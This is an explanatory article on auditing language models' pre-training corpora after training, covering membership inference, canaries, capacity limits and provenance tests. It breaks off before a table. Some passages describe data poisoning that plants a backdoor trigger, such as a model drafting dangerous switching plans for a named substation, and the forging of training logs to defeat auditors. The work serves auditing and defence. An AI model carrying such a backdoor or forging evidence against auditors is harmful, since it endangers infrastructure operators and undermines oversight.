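# Auditing the Pre-training Data of AI Models After Training

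## What auditing a training corpus means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this mostly in pre-training, a long first round of training on a body of text called the pre-training corpus. Auditing the corpus means finding out what text it contained and how that text got there, with evidence an outsider could check. Authors and publishers want audits because they suspect developers of using their work without permission. Organisations that run armed forces or power grids worry that somebody may have planted material in the corpus to make the model misbehave.

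A developer with good records can look up the answers to an audit's questions. A buyer usually has only the finished model, and people disagree about how much anyone can learn about the training data from that.

### From web pages to weights

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest recent accounts of pre-training and documents each stage of building a family of models. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They first used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. About 38.8 billion documents remained.

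Then they removed duplicates in three passes. The first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. The second grouped near-identical pages, such as one article under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled page in each group. The third cut long stretches of text that recurred across the pool. This left 9.7 billion documents, or 36.5 terabytes of plain text.

The team chose what to train on only after this. Classifiers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team drew a different amount from each of the 480 bins. In one example, the worst 40% of a topic is left out and the best 5% is included seven times. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from web pages and the rest from scientific PDFs, code and some smaller sources.

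A token is a whole number that stands for a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The developer fixes the list of pieces beforehand. The list for the Gemma 4 models has 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

Training works through the tokens in batches. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, start out random. At each position in a batch the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training program checks what probability *p* the model gave to the token that actually follows. The average of −log *p* over the batch is the loss, which is large when the predictions were poor. The program works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one such step as

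(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch of data, and s for some running totals that the update rule carries from step to step. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, took 4 million tokens per batch, so its pre-training ran to well over a million steps. Each step replaces the old weights with new ones. The batch itself goes nowhere in this formula except into the change it makes to θ and s.

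### What a buyer receives

The developer then trains the model in shorter rounds. The last, called post-training, shapes how the model answers questions and follows instructions. A developer who releases the resulting model provides its weights, the design needed to run them, the token list and some documentation, but usually not the corpus.

The documentation can be very thin. Google DeepMind describes the pre-training data of Gemma 4 in a single sentence, which lists web documents, code, images and audio and gives a cutoff date of January 2025 but no token count. Microsoft AI (2026) gives a little more detail about its model MAI-Thinking-1, reporting 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written material and listing categories such as books, news and academic papers. European Union law also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data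 on a set template. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, gave Google's summary a C for transparency (*Gemma 4*, 2026), partly because Google had written a general description where the template required a list of large public datasets.

Disclosure seems to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the most opaque areas. Some of the drop may come from new indicators and from companies that the index had not scored before.

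Suppose the operator of a national electricity grid wants a model to search its maintenance manuals and draft switching plans, which list the breakers to open and close, in order, before a crew works on a line. The operator wants to run the model on its own machines. A supplier offers one with 8 billion weights (about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each), trained on 15 trillion tokens. The supplier also provides a one-page data statement with the token count, a cutoff date, rounded percentages for a few broad categories, and a sentence about filtering.

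The offer is realistic. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 8 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* describes the data as "A new mix of publicly available online data". *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public corpus of similar size, 15 trillion tokens, built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl.

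### Four different questions

People use "audit" for quite different jobs. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) defines training-data auditing as checking whether data of interest was used to train a model. That covers only part of what the grid operator would want to know.

| Question | The grid operator's version |
|---|---|
| Composition: what was the corpus made of, and in what proportions? | How much of it was electrical engineering, and in which languages? |
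| Membership: was a given item in it? | Did it include the network plan that leaked from our control room? |
| Provenance: where did each part come from, and who could have altered it? | Who collected the web pages, and through whose hands did they pass? |
| Hidden content: does something in it cause behaviour that users do not expect? | Will the model draft a dangerous switching plan whenever one particular substation is named? |

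Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, has an unusually precise composition table: 35.00% English web pages, 35.47% code, 23.87% science and technical material, and small amounts of other data. But the web pages came partly from Common Crawl and partly from outside providers that Reflection AI does not name.

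A corpus's composition can refer to the text available for training or to the text the model trained on. Beam's developers had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens but trained on 23.8 trillion, because they repeated the material they valued most. Code made up about 27% of the distinct tokens and 35% of the training. The developers used only 1.19 trillion of the 1.67 trillion tokens available from multilingual web pages, so more than a quarter of that text never reached the model. An auditor could therefore find a page in the available corpus that had no part in shaping the model's behaviour.

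Percentages also don't show whether a corpus contains a particular document. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the software developer Willison quoted Meta's breakdown of its 15 trillion tokens (roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual) and called it "somewhat opaque". The leaked network plan could be in any of those categories, or not in the corpus at all.

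Even if the grid operator proved that the plan was in the corpus, it would still not know where the developer had found it. Deduplication makes the source harder to trace. When a document has been reposted many times, the Olmo 3 procedure keeps the copy with the latest crawl date, so even an accurate source list may point to whoever reposted the plan last.

Good provenance does not rule out hidden content. A developer may know exactly who archived a public forum and when, but anybody with an account could have posted there. If someone planted 250 pages of 1,000 tokens each, they would add 250,000 tokens out of 15 trillion, or one part in 60 million, which is too little to change any percentage in the data statement. If the operator's engineers happened to find bad behaviour in testing, they would know that something was wrong with the model, but not which pages caused it, or whether any did.

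### Three levels of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that how much an investigation of an AI system can establish depends first on the investigator's access. For training data, three levels of access matter, and Liu and Sharma describe them much as follows.

| Level | What the auditor has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Queries to the model and the outputs it returns | A model that runs only on its developer's servers |
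| Open weights | The weights and the design as well, so the auditor can run, inspect and modify the model freely | Gemma 4, Beam, the grid operator's model |
| Open training | The training data, the procedure and its settings as well | Olmo 3 |

Moving from API access to open weights helps a lot with studying a model's behaviour but much less with studying its training corpus. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) matched evaluation techniques to the access each one needs. They marked evaluations of the data as impossible even with "white-box" access, meaning full access to the weights and everything the model computes. Such evaluations need what they call "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, source code and the data itself.

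The older term "white-box access" is ambiguous here. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* counts the training data as part of white-box access. The grid operator lacks white-box access by that definition but has it by the one Casper and colleagues use. A supplier who promises "a white-box audit" could mean either.

Open training is the best case, though it still requires some trust. Ettinger and colleagues describe the training mixes they released as reconstructions of the data their runs sampled. An outsider can read all of this data, but would need a further record, made during training, to confirm that it produced the model's weights.

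### Why use is easier to show than non-use

A claim that the plan was used concerns at least one of a million or more batches, while a claim that it was not used concerns all of them.

A single strong piece of evidence can establish that a model was trained on a document. If the model completes page after page of the leaked plan word for word, coincidence is implausible. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) reject most statistical methods for proving that a developer used a document in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, but they accept the recovery of long passages as proof because they assume that a model would almost never produce them without training on the text.

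Whether a text was in the corpus depends on how membership is defined. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines it through runs of *n* consecutive tokens that a document shares with the training data. If *n* is the length of the whole document, only an exact copy counts, so changing one word is enough to exclude it. With a smaller *n*, partial copies count too. Under the stricter definition, a model may therefore recite a document that was never in its corpus. The difference might matter to a court, but hardly to the grid operator, whose secrets got in either way.

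If a model cannot recite the plan, that proves much less, because the model may have trained on it once and retained little. To conclude anything from this, an auditor needs to know how the same model would behave if the developer had left the plan out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody outside the developer can find this out, because the rest of the training set is unknown and retraining a large model costs too much.

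*CaLLM* (2026) examines whether a set of test tasks had been in the training data of Gemma 3, an earlier Google model. The researchers compared 500 of the tasks with 309 Wikipedia pages that were probably old enough to be in the corpus and 97 that were probably too new. The tasks looked more like the new pages, so the researchers concluded that the set was "likely not" in the data. They acknowledged that the method is only a heuristic and that they had guessed which Wikipedia pages Google used.

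A deeper obstacle to proving that a model did not train on something is that different datasets can produce the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed, for standard models and datasets, that two datasets with no item in common can lead to practically identical weights. This is possible because a training step depends on the batch only through its average gradient, and quite different batches can move the weights in almost the same direction. Strictly, this also weakens proofs that a model did train on something. But someone would have to deliberately construct a dataset that lacks the plan and still produces a model that reproduces it, whereas models often fail to reproduce a plan they did train on.

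Developers also have trouble proving that they did not train on an item. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner, accused of using an item, could forge a training log that omits it and produces nearly the same weights. The forged log can pass a check because the checker has to tolerate small mismatches caused by hardware and software noise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that this appears to leave two equally valid claims, one that the model trained on the item and one that it did not. A log that the developer could have written afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the item was not used.

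### The claim that models cannot be audited

On 25 March 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *Australia's copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision* in its online magazine, The Strategist. The article is mainly about copyright. It argues that Australian law prevents developers from training advanced models at home, so the country's defence systems will come to depend on foreign models. It says such models "cannot be meaningfully audited after training" because the behaviours in their weights are "not legible to external review", and adds, "What can be verified is what went in". Its main evidence of danger is research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

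The passage treats checking the corpus and checking the model's behaviour as the same thing. It also doesn't make clear whether "cannot" refers to a limit of science or to suppliers' current practices. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank, makes only a claim about current practices. It says organisations that buy AI products have "limited or no insight" into the underlying pre-training, datasets and weights, which suppliers could change by publishing more.

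Evidence can get a grip on the ASPI claim once it is in pieces:

1. *Nobody can recover the composition of a corpus from the finished model.* Researchers can test this on models whose corpora are public. An estimate that came close to the true mix would count against it.
2. *Nobody can establish membership from the finished model.* As a claim about all items this is already too strong, given what long verbatim passages can show. As a claim about proving absence it looks much better.
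3. *Nobody can establish provenance from the finished model.* To refute this, someone would have to get from the weights to a supplier or a chain of custody, and nothing in the training step records either.
4. *No outside reviewer can find hidden behaviour in the weights.* Here the natural experiment is to plant backdoors and see whether people who do not know the trigger can find them. Reliable success would refute the absolute version, though a more careful attacker might still get through.
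5. *What went in can be verified.* For this to help a buyer, a full list of the data has to exist, the list has to be the one that produced these particular weights, and an inspector has to be able to recognise the harmful part on seeing it. Forged logs cast doubt on the match between list and weights. The 250 documents cast doubt on the inspection, since the grid operator's inspector would be looking for them among 15 trillion tokens.

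## Why the weights do not preserve the corpus

Two arguments suggest that nobody can recover the training corpus from a finished model: the weights are far too small to hold the text, and many different corpora could have produced the same weights. Both arguments have solid support, but each proves less than it seems to. Researchers have also found that weights keep faint traces of the training data.

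### How much text fits in the weights

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the storage capacity of language models by using them to compress text. If a model assigns probability *p* to the next token, a compression program can encode that token in −log₂ *p* bits, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. If using the model shortens the encoding of a text by 100 bits, the model holds 100 bits of information about that text.

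With ordinary text, much of the saving comes from general knowledge. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can predict the answer to a sum it never saw. The team therefore generated random strings of 64 tokens, picking each token with equal chance from a list of 2,048, so that each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any saving must come from the model having stored the strings.

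Researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of bits a model stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits stored per weight.

The grid operator's model has 8 billion weights, so at 3.6 bits per weight it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens come to roughly 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token, nearly 17,000 times that capacity. Ordinary text is repetitive, and a very good compressor might reduce it to one bit per byte, but this would still leave 7.5 terabytes, about 2,000 times the capacity. The model would have room for about two bits per 1,000-token page, compared with the roughly 4,000 bits needed to store a compressed page.

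The figure of 3.6 is an extrapolation here, since the operator's model is 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. It is also a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) put the capacity for factual knowledge lower, at about 2 bits per weight. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the argument:

| Assumed capacity | Total for 8 billion weights | How many times larger the compressed corpus is |
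|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per weight (facts) | 2 gigabytes | 3,750 |
| 3.6 bits per weight (random strings) | 3.6 gigabytes | about 2,000 |
| 16 bits per weight (every bit in the file) | 16 gigabytes | about 470 |

We can derive the 16-bit figure without an experiment, because a file cannot hold more information than it has bits. So no method, however good, will recover the whole corpus from these weights.

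This doesn't show that any particular page is missing. If the leaked network plan ran to 50 pages, it would compress to about 25 kilobytes, and the model has room for more than 100,000 documents of that size. Models also store text very unevenly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word when the models are larger and when the text appeared more often in the data. A page that many sites had copied, or that the developer repeated on purpose, could therefore take up far more than its two bits. The model also has room for planted material, since 250 malicious pages would compress to about 125 kilobytes.

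The capacity argument is even weaker against estimates of composition. A list of the sampling rates for all 480 bins in the Olmo 3 corpus would fit in less than a kilobyte. There is also some reason to expect traces of the mix to survive training. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text, the models began by storing particular passages. Once the data outgrew their capacity, they stored less about individual passages and learned more of what many passages had in common. A model may keep almost none of the French pages it trained on and still write good French, so an auditor can still learn something about the mix. If composition is hard to recover, it must be for some reason other than limited storage.

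### Different corpora, same weights

A model's weights cannot uniquely identify its training corpus. Eight billion 16-bit weights occupy 128 billion bits, so they can take at most 2^(128 billion) different values. If 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text compress to 60 trillion bits, there are roughly 2^(60 trillion) plausible corpora of that length. With every other setting fixed, training turns each corpus into one set of weights, so a vast number of corpora must produce the same weights.

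The counting argument doesn't identify a pair of such corpora, though, or show that they would differ in ways that matter to an auditor. Research on data forging addresses both problems. It grew out of privacy laws that in some places give people the right to have their data removed. A model's owner might avoid the cost of retraining by leaving the model unchanged and forging the training log.

Such a log lists the weights before each step and the batch used in it, and an inspector who recomputes a step accepts any mismatch up to a small tolerance ε. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues kept all the weights in the log and changed only the batches. To hide an item in batch *B*, a forger needs some other batch *B′* without the item, such that

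‖g(B) − g(B′)‖ ≤ ε

where *g* is a batch's average gradient and the bars measure the distance between the two gradients. The forger draws many candidate batches at random from the rest of the data and keeps the one whose update comes closest. The team also proved that, for any tolerance above zero, the chance that a match exists approaches certainty as batches grow, provided the two datasets come from the same source. The reason is that averages over large samples from one source tend towards the same value.

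Whether forgery is feasible depends heavily on whether ε may be above zero. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a match with ε = 0 an exact forgery and one with a small positive ε an approximate forgery. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues identified conditions that rule out exact forgery at a given training step, meaning that no second set of data samples can produce the same weights at that step. The conditions take little computation to check at any saved point in a training run, and they held at every point the team sampled, including points that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The team also found that small errors in single steps grew during training until the final models were clearly different. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

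An inspector who has the original hardware, software and random seeds can reasonably demand an exact match (ε = 0). In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues reran training steps with every source of randomness switched off. The results matched exactly on the same type of graphics chip but differed by about 10⁻⁶ in absolute terms on a different type, where an inspector who demanded an exact match would have rejected an honest log.

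The team then tested whether the mismatch from a forgery could pass for noise of this size, and it mostly could not. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times larger than the noise at the higher numerical precisions, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit number format. Forgers came closest when they replaced one item in a batch of 100 and the training used bfloat16. The mismatch was then sometimes no larger than the noise, because the other 99 items largely masked the change.

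Pre-training probably resembles that last case more than the others. The smaller Olmo 3 model used batches of 4 million tokens, so a 1,000-token page is one part in 4,000 of a batch. But the largest model in the forging tests had fewer than 6 million weights, and the results varied considerably with the item and the stage of training, so applying them to large models is a guess.

Forgers could also look for replacement data outside the original dataset. Suliman and colleagues proved that for some simple networks, infinitely many different batches give exactly the same gradient. Most of these batches are useless to a forger because they contain things like pixel values that no real image could have. They suspect that finding a valid batch is computationally infeasible. Finding valid text should be at least as hard, since tokens are whole numbers that a forger cannot adjust by tiny amounts.

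*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) studies how rare suitable replacements are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of data that can stand in for a given item shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance, ε. The paper concludes that a forger would have to use unusual data, which a statistical test could detect. This gives inspectors more assurance when they can set a very small tolerance than when noise forces them to set a larger one.

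The final weights alone still do not single out one corpus, although it would be wrong to say that any developer can easily invent a second corpus that gives exactly the same weights. The replies to forging don't refute this, because they assume the inspector has a training log containing the weights before and after a step and the batch that supposedly connects them. The grid operator has only the final weights. Suliman and colleagues say it is an open question whether a wholly different series of honest steps could also reach those weights.

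If small differences do grow during training, weights work a little like a file's fingerprint. Somebody with the full corpus and the exact procedure could rerun the training, at enormous expense, and compare the results, but could not reconstruct the corpus from the weights. Unlike a good fingerprint, which reveals nothing about a file's contents, weights do reveal something about the training data.

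### Traces of the training order

Models tend to remember recent training data better than older data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model derives from another. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment with new text written over older text that was not fully removed.

Suppose a developer suspects that a competitor is selling a modified copy of its model. The developer can take passages from its own training data, record when each one appeared in training, and check whether the suspect model tends to give higher probabilities to later passages. Developers usually shuffle their data at random before training, so an unrelated model should show this tendency only by chance. The developer can calculate exactly how likely an unrelated model is to produce a given result, which makes it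 easy to control the false positive rate, meaning how often the test flags an unrelated model.

The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes even tiny correlations detectable. With a million passages, chance would produce a correlation of 0.01 or more less than once in 10²² tries. But an auditor could learn almost nothing from that correlation about when the model saw any single passage, or whether it saw it at all.

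The researchers tried the test on more than 40 modified versions of Pythia and OLMo models, two families whose developers published the training data in order. In all but six cases, the odds of getting the result by chance were at most about one in 100 million. After training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, one OLMo model still showed traces of the order of its first pass through the data, although the researchers needed 256 million tokens of queries to detect them.

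In one case, the test came close to auditing a corpus. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the Pile, a public dataset, with duplicates removed. The test gave overwhelming evidence that the developers had instead used the version with duplicates. Researchers had commonly used this model to study how training works, apparently without noticing the error. Testing a finished model can therefore reveal an error in its data statement, at least when an auditor has both candidate datasets and knows the order in which the developer would have used the data in each.

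The auditor needs very little access to the suspect model. The test worked even when the researchers had to estimate probabilities from the model's text replies. But the auditor also needs ordered training data, which is normally available only when a model is trained openly, and the grid operator's supplier has provided no data.

Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their data private could disclose part of the training order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. If the operator's supplier did this, the operator could check that the model came from a run that used those articles in that sequence, but would learn nothing about the rest of the corpus. The operator would also need to know that the supplier had fixed the sequence before training, because otherwise the supplier could score articles with the finished model, sort them by probability and present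 the result as the training order.

### Reconstructing data from the weights

A more direct approach is to search for texts that would explain how the weights changed. Researchers have had some success reconstructing training images from weights by adjusting an invented image in small steps until it fits the weights. This doesn't work with text, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects texts from an existing pool instead of generating them.

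The method applies to fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a pre-trained model, and needs the weights from before and after that round. The difference between them gives the overall direction in which the fine-tuning data moved the model. For each text in the pool, the method computes the direction in which training on it would have moved the original weights. It then builds up a set of texts whose combined effect is in the observed direction. Choosing the texts that individually fit best worked badly because they were too similar to each other.

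In one experiment the team fine-tuned a model with 355 million weights to sort news stories into four topics. The program then used the finished model to label 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the real training data, and selected 1,000. A fresh copy of the original model trained on this selection sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for training on 1,000 random passages and 88% for training on the real data. The method did less well on a task with 14 categories, where accuracy was 60% with the selected passages, 40% with random passages and 88% with the real data.

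Training on the selected passages gave much of the benefit of training on the real data, though the passages did not resemble it closely. The team measured how far each set was in meaning from the real data, with lower scores meaning closer. A sample of the real data scored 0.685, the selected passages 1.07, and random passages 1.11. An auditor who assumed the selected passages resembled the true training set would be badly misled. The problem of many corpora can therefore arise without a forger. The method's selections were closer to the true data when the pool contained that data, and became closer still as its share of the pool grew.

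An auditor therefore needs the earlier weights and a pool of candidate texts, preferably one that includes the actual training texts. The method also assumes the auditor knows the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, although a wrong guess did little harm in the team's tests.

For pre-training, the earlier weights are the random numbers the developer started from, which the grid operator doesn't have. Even with them, the search would be much harder, because the effect of a text on the weights changes as training proceeds, and pre-training takes a million steps or more. The news model trained on at most 640,000 tokens, or about 2.6 megabytes of text, and could store about 160 megabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. The operator's model, by contrast, trained on a corpus thousands of times larger than it could store. If the supplier released the weights from both before and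 after post-training, the operator might learn something about the post-training data, but still couldn't recover the pre-training corpus.

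## Testing whether a given document was used

The grid operator only needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the leaked network plan. The operator already has a copy, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the plan from the weights. Researchers call this kind of test membership inference.

### The test and its error rates

Most tests start from the loss, averaged here over the tokens of a single text. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so an unusually low loss is some evidence of use. In the simplest version, the auditor picks a threshold τ and concludes that model *f* trained on text *x* if

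ℓ(f, x) < τ

where ℓ(f, x) is the model's loss on *x*.

Models also predict some texts well without training on them. A page of standard safety warnings has a low loss under almost any model. Some tests correct for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, using ordinary file compression. Others subtract the text's loss under a second model, called the reference model. Ideally, the reference model is identical to the suspect model except that it never trained on the text.

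The true positive rate is the share of training texts that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the test scores a random training text as more likely to have been used than a random unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For an accusation, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate matters more than the AUC.

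Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate for a single document with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer has collected the plan along with everything else, and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The false positive rate is then

FPR = Pr[ℓ(f, x) < τ], for f drawn from Train(D₀)

where D₀ is the corpus without the plan. The probability is over everything random in training, such as the starting weights. In this definition the document stays fixed and the model varies.

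### Why outsiders cannot measure the false positive rate

To estimate this probability directly, an auditor would train many models without the plan and count how often the loss fell below the threshold. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model because they lack the corpus and the budget. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no membership test, existing or future, can prove that a developer used an ordinary document.

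Auditors usually work around this by keeping the one model they have and varying the text: they collect documents that the model cannot have trained on and count how many the test flags. But this measures a different probability, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example of a "bad" model. Suppose that models trained without *x* have, by chance, a loss on *x* of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. If the test flags texts with a loss below 0.5, the true false positive rate for *x* is 50%. An auditor who checks the other unseen texts will find no false positives, however many they check.

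Finding suitable unseen texts is also a practical problem. Texts published after the model's cutoff date are the obvious choice, but they mention newer events, people and products, so a model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Das, Zhang and Tramèr had earlier shown that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat published membership tests on several benchmarks by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

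Some researchers therefore compare documents from just before and just after the cutoff. This reduces the shift, but it only works for documents published in that narrow window, so it would help the grid operator only if the plan leaked then. The developer may also have collected the site a year earlier, in which case none of the compared documents were in the corpus, even if the developer used plenty of older material from the same site.

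Authors could instead use their own unpublished drafts as controls and test whether a model predicts the published version much better. But a model could do so without having been trained on that version. Final versions tend to be more polished and, more seriously, publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still predict the real text better than a copy with the other name, because so many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter.

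The grid operator would have the same problem if it compared the leaked plan with an unreleased revision. After the leak, forum posts might have quoted the plan's substation names and line ratings. A model trained on those posts could predict the leaked version better than the revision without having trained on the plan itself.

### Random strings chosen before training

Zhang and colleagues show that the false positive rate can be bounded if the document's author makes a random choice before publication. The author picks a string *x* uniformly at random from a set 𝒳 and includes it in the published document. After the model is released, an auditor computes the model's loss on every string in 𝒳 and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. The auditor claims that the model was trained on the document if *x* is among the top *k*.

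Now suppose that the developer did not train on *x*, and that nothing else in the corpus depended on which string the author drew. Any particular model *f* then puts the strings in an order that has nothing to do with the draw. At most *k* of them can be in the top *k*, so the chance that the author drew one of those is at most *k*/|𝒳|, where |𝒳| is the number of strings. This is true of every model that training could have produced, so it is also true on average:

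FPR = Pr[rank(f, x, 𝒳) ≤ k] ≤ k/|𝒳|

The auditor doesn't need to retrain anything or know what else was in the corpus. The "bad" model isn't a problem here either, because even if it has a strangely low loss on some string, the author is unlikely to have drawn that string.

For example, a newspaper might attach a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers. If the published number has the lowest loss, the false positive rate is at most one in a billion. If the newspaper accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the number only has to be among the ten million with the lowest loss.

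Computing a billion losses is a lot of work, so the auditor can instead draw 999 alternatives at random and rank them with the real number, making 1,000 candidates. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions, so it comes first at most 0.1% of the time and in the top ten at most 1% of the time. A bound below 0.1% requires more than 999 alternatives.

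A random string planted in a document to test whether a model was trained on it is called a canary. Authors can hide one in a web page's code, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it and write about it. They must also be able to show that they chose it before training. Otherwise they could search the finished model for a string with a low loss and claim to have published it. Watermarks can be sound for the same reason. The author uses a random key to steer the choice of words slightly, and later tests the model's output for traces of that key.

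None of this helps the grid operator with the model on offer, because the operator planted nothing in the plan before it leaked. The operator could put canaries in its manuals from now on, which might help with future models. But these would only cover its own documents, so they wouldn't reveal whether a model was trained on malicious pages that an attacker posted on a public forum.

### How strong the tests are

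A test can have a known false positive rate and still miss most training texts. Researchers can measure both error rates on models whose corpora are public. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Except on code from GitHub, no test had an AUC above 0.6. They attribute the low scores partly to the size of the corpus and to training on most texts only about once. Unused texts also overlapped heavily with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unused Wikipedia articles appeared in the corpus.

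Those tests used fairly little computing power, so one that used more might have done better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Their test compares a text's loss under the suspect model with its losses under reference models that did and did not train on it. They first trained each model on a single pass through about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power. In this setup, with 128 reference models per attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7, with 0.699 for models with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. For one model, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most strongly were not in the training data.

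The AUC rose to 0.753 for a model trained on a smaller corpus and to 0.797 for one that saw the same data ten times. But for many training texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and the verdict could flip when the random seed changed. Although the "bad" model is an extreme case, results for individual documents do depend on randomness in training.

Results are similar for newer and larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. It matched used and unused texts by vocabulary, and where possible by date and quality, so closely that a classifier looking only at the words did no better than guessing. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68, and one of these divided the loss by the text's compressed size. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. Deliberately mismatching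 the texts changed AUCs by as much as 0.42.

The clearest evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran mid-training, a shorter stage that follows the main pre-training run, for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. The original developer had published the data order, so they could repeat the stage exactly except for the documents they swapped in. They made 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The developer's model had seen the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it served as a nearly perfect reference of a kind that auditors of commercial models don't have.

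The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once. In 85.4% of pairs, training improved the model's predictions more for the inserted document than for its partner, so one exposure has a measurable effect. But a test with a 1% false positive rate detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined version that allowed for noise in each document's score detected 8.8%. Results varied widely by type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test detected 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

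Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high if an auditor screens many documents. Suppose 200 documents in a pool of 100,000 were in the training data. The basic test would correctly flag about eight of them, along with about 998 documents that the developer never used.

More copies make a document easier to detect. The test caught 6% of scientific papers that the model was trained on once, 14% of those it was trained on twice, 41% of those it was trained on four times and 79% of those it was trained on eight times. The last three figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. After the researchers put both models through the developer's full post-training procedure, 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained, so later training doesn't necessarily erase the evidence.

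### Pooling evidence from many documents

Auditors can respond to these weak results by testing a whole collection at once. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents. They build on dataset inference, in which an auditor compares scores for a suspect collection with scores for a similar collection that the model never saw. Small differences in scores that mean little for one document can add up across many documents.

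Banaei and colleagues found that pooling helped a lot. The table gives their results for three reference models. The last column is the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting use at a 5% false positive rate.

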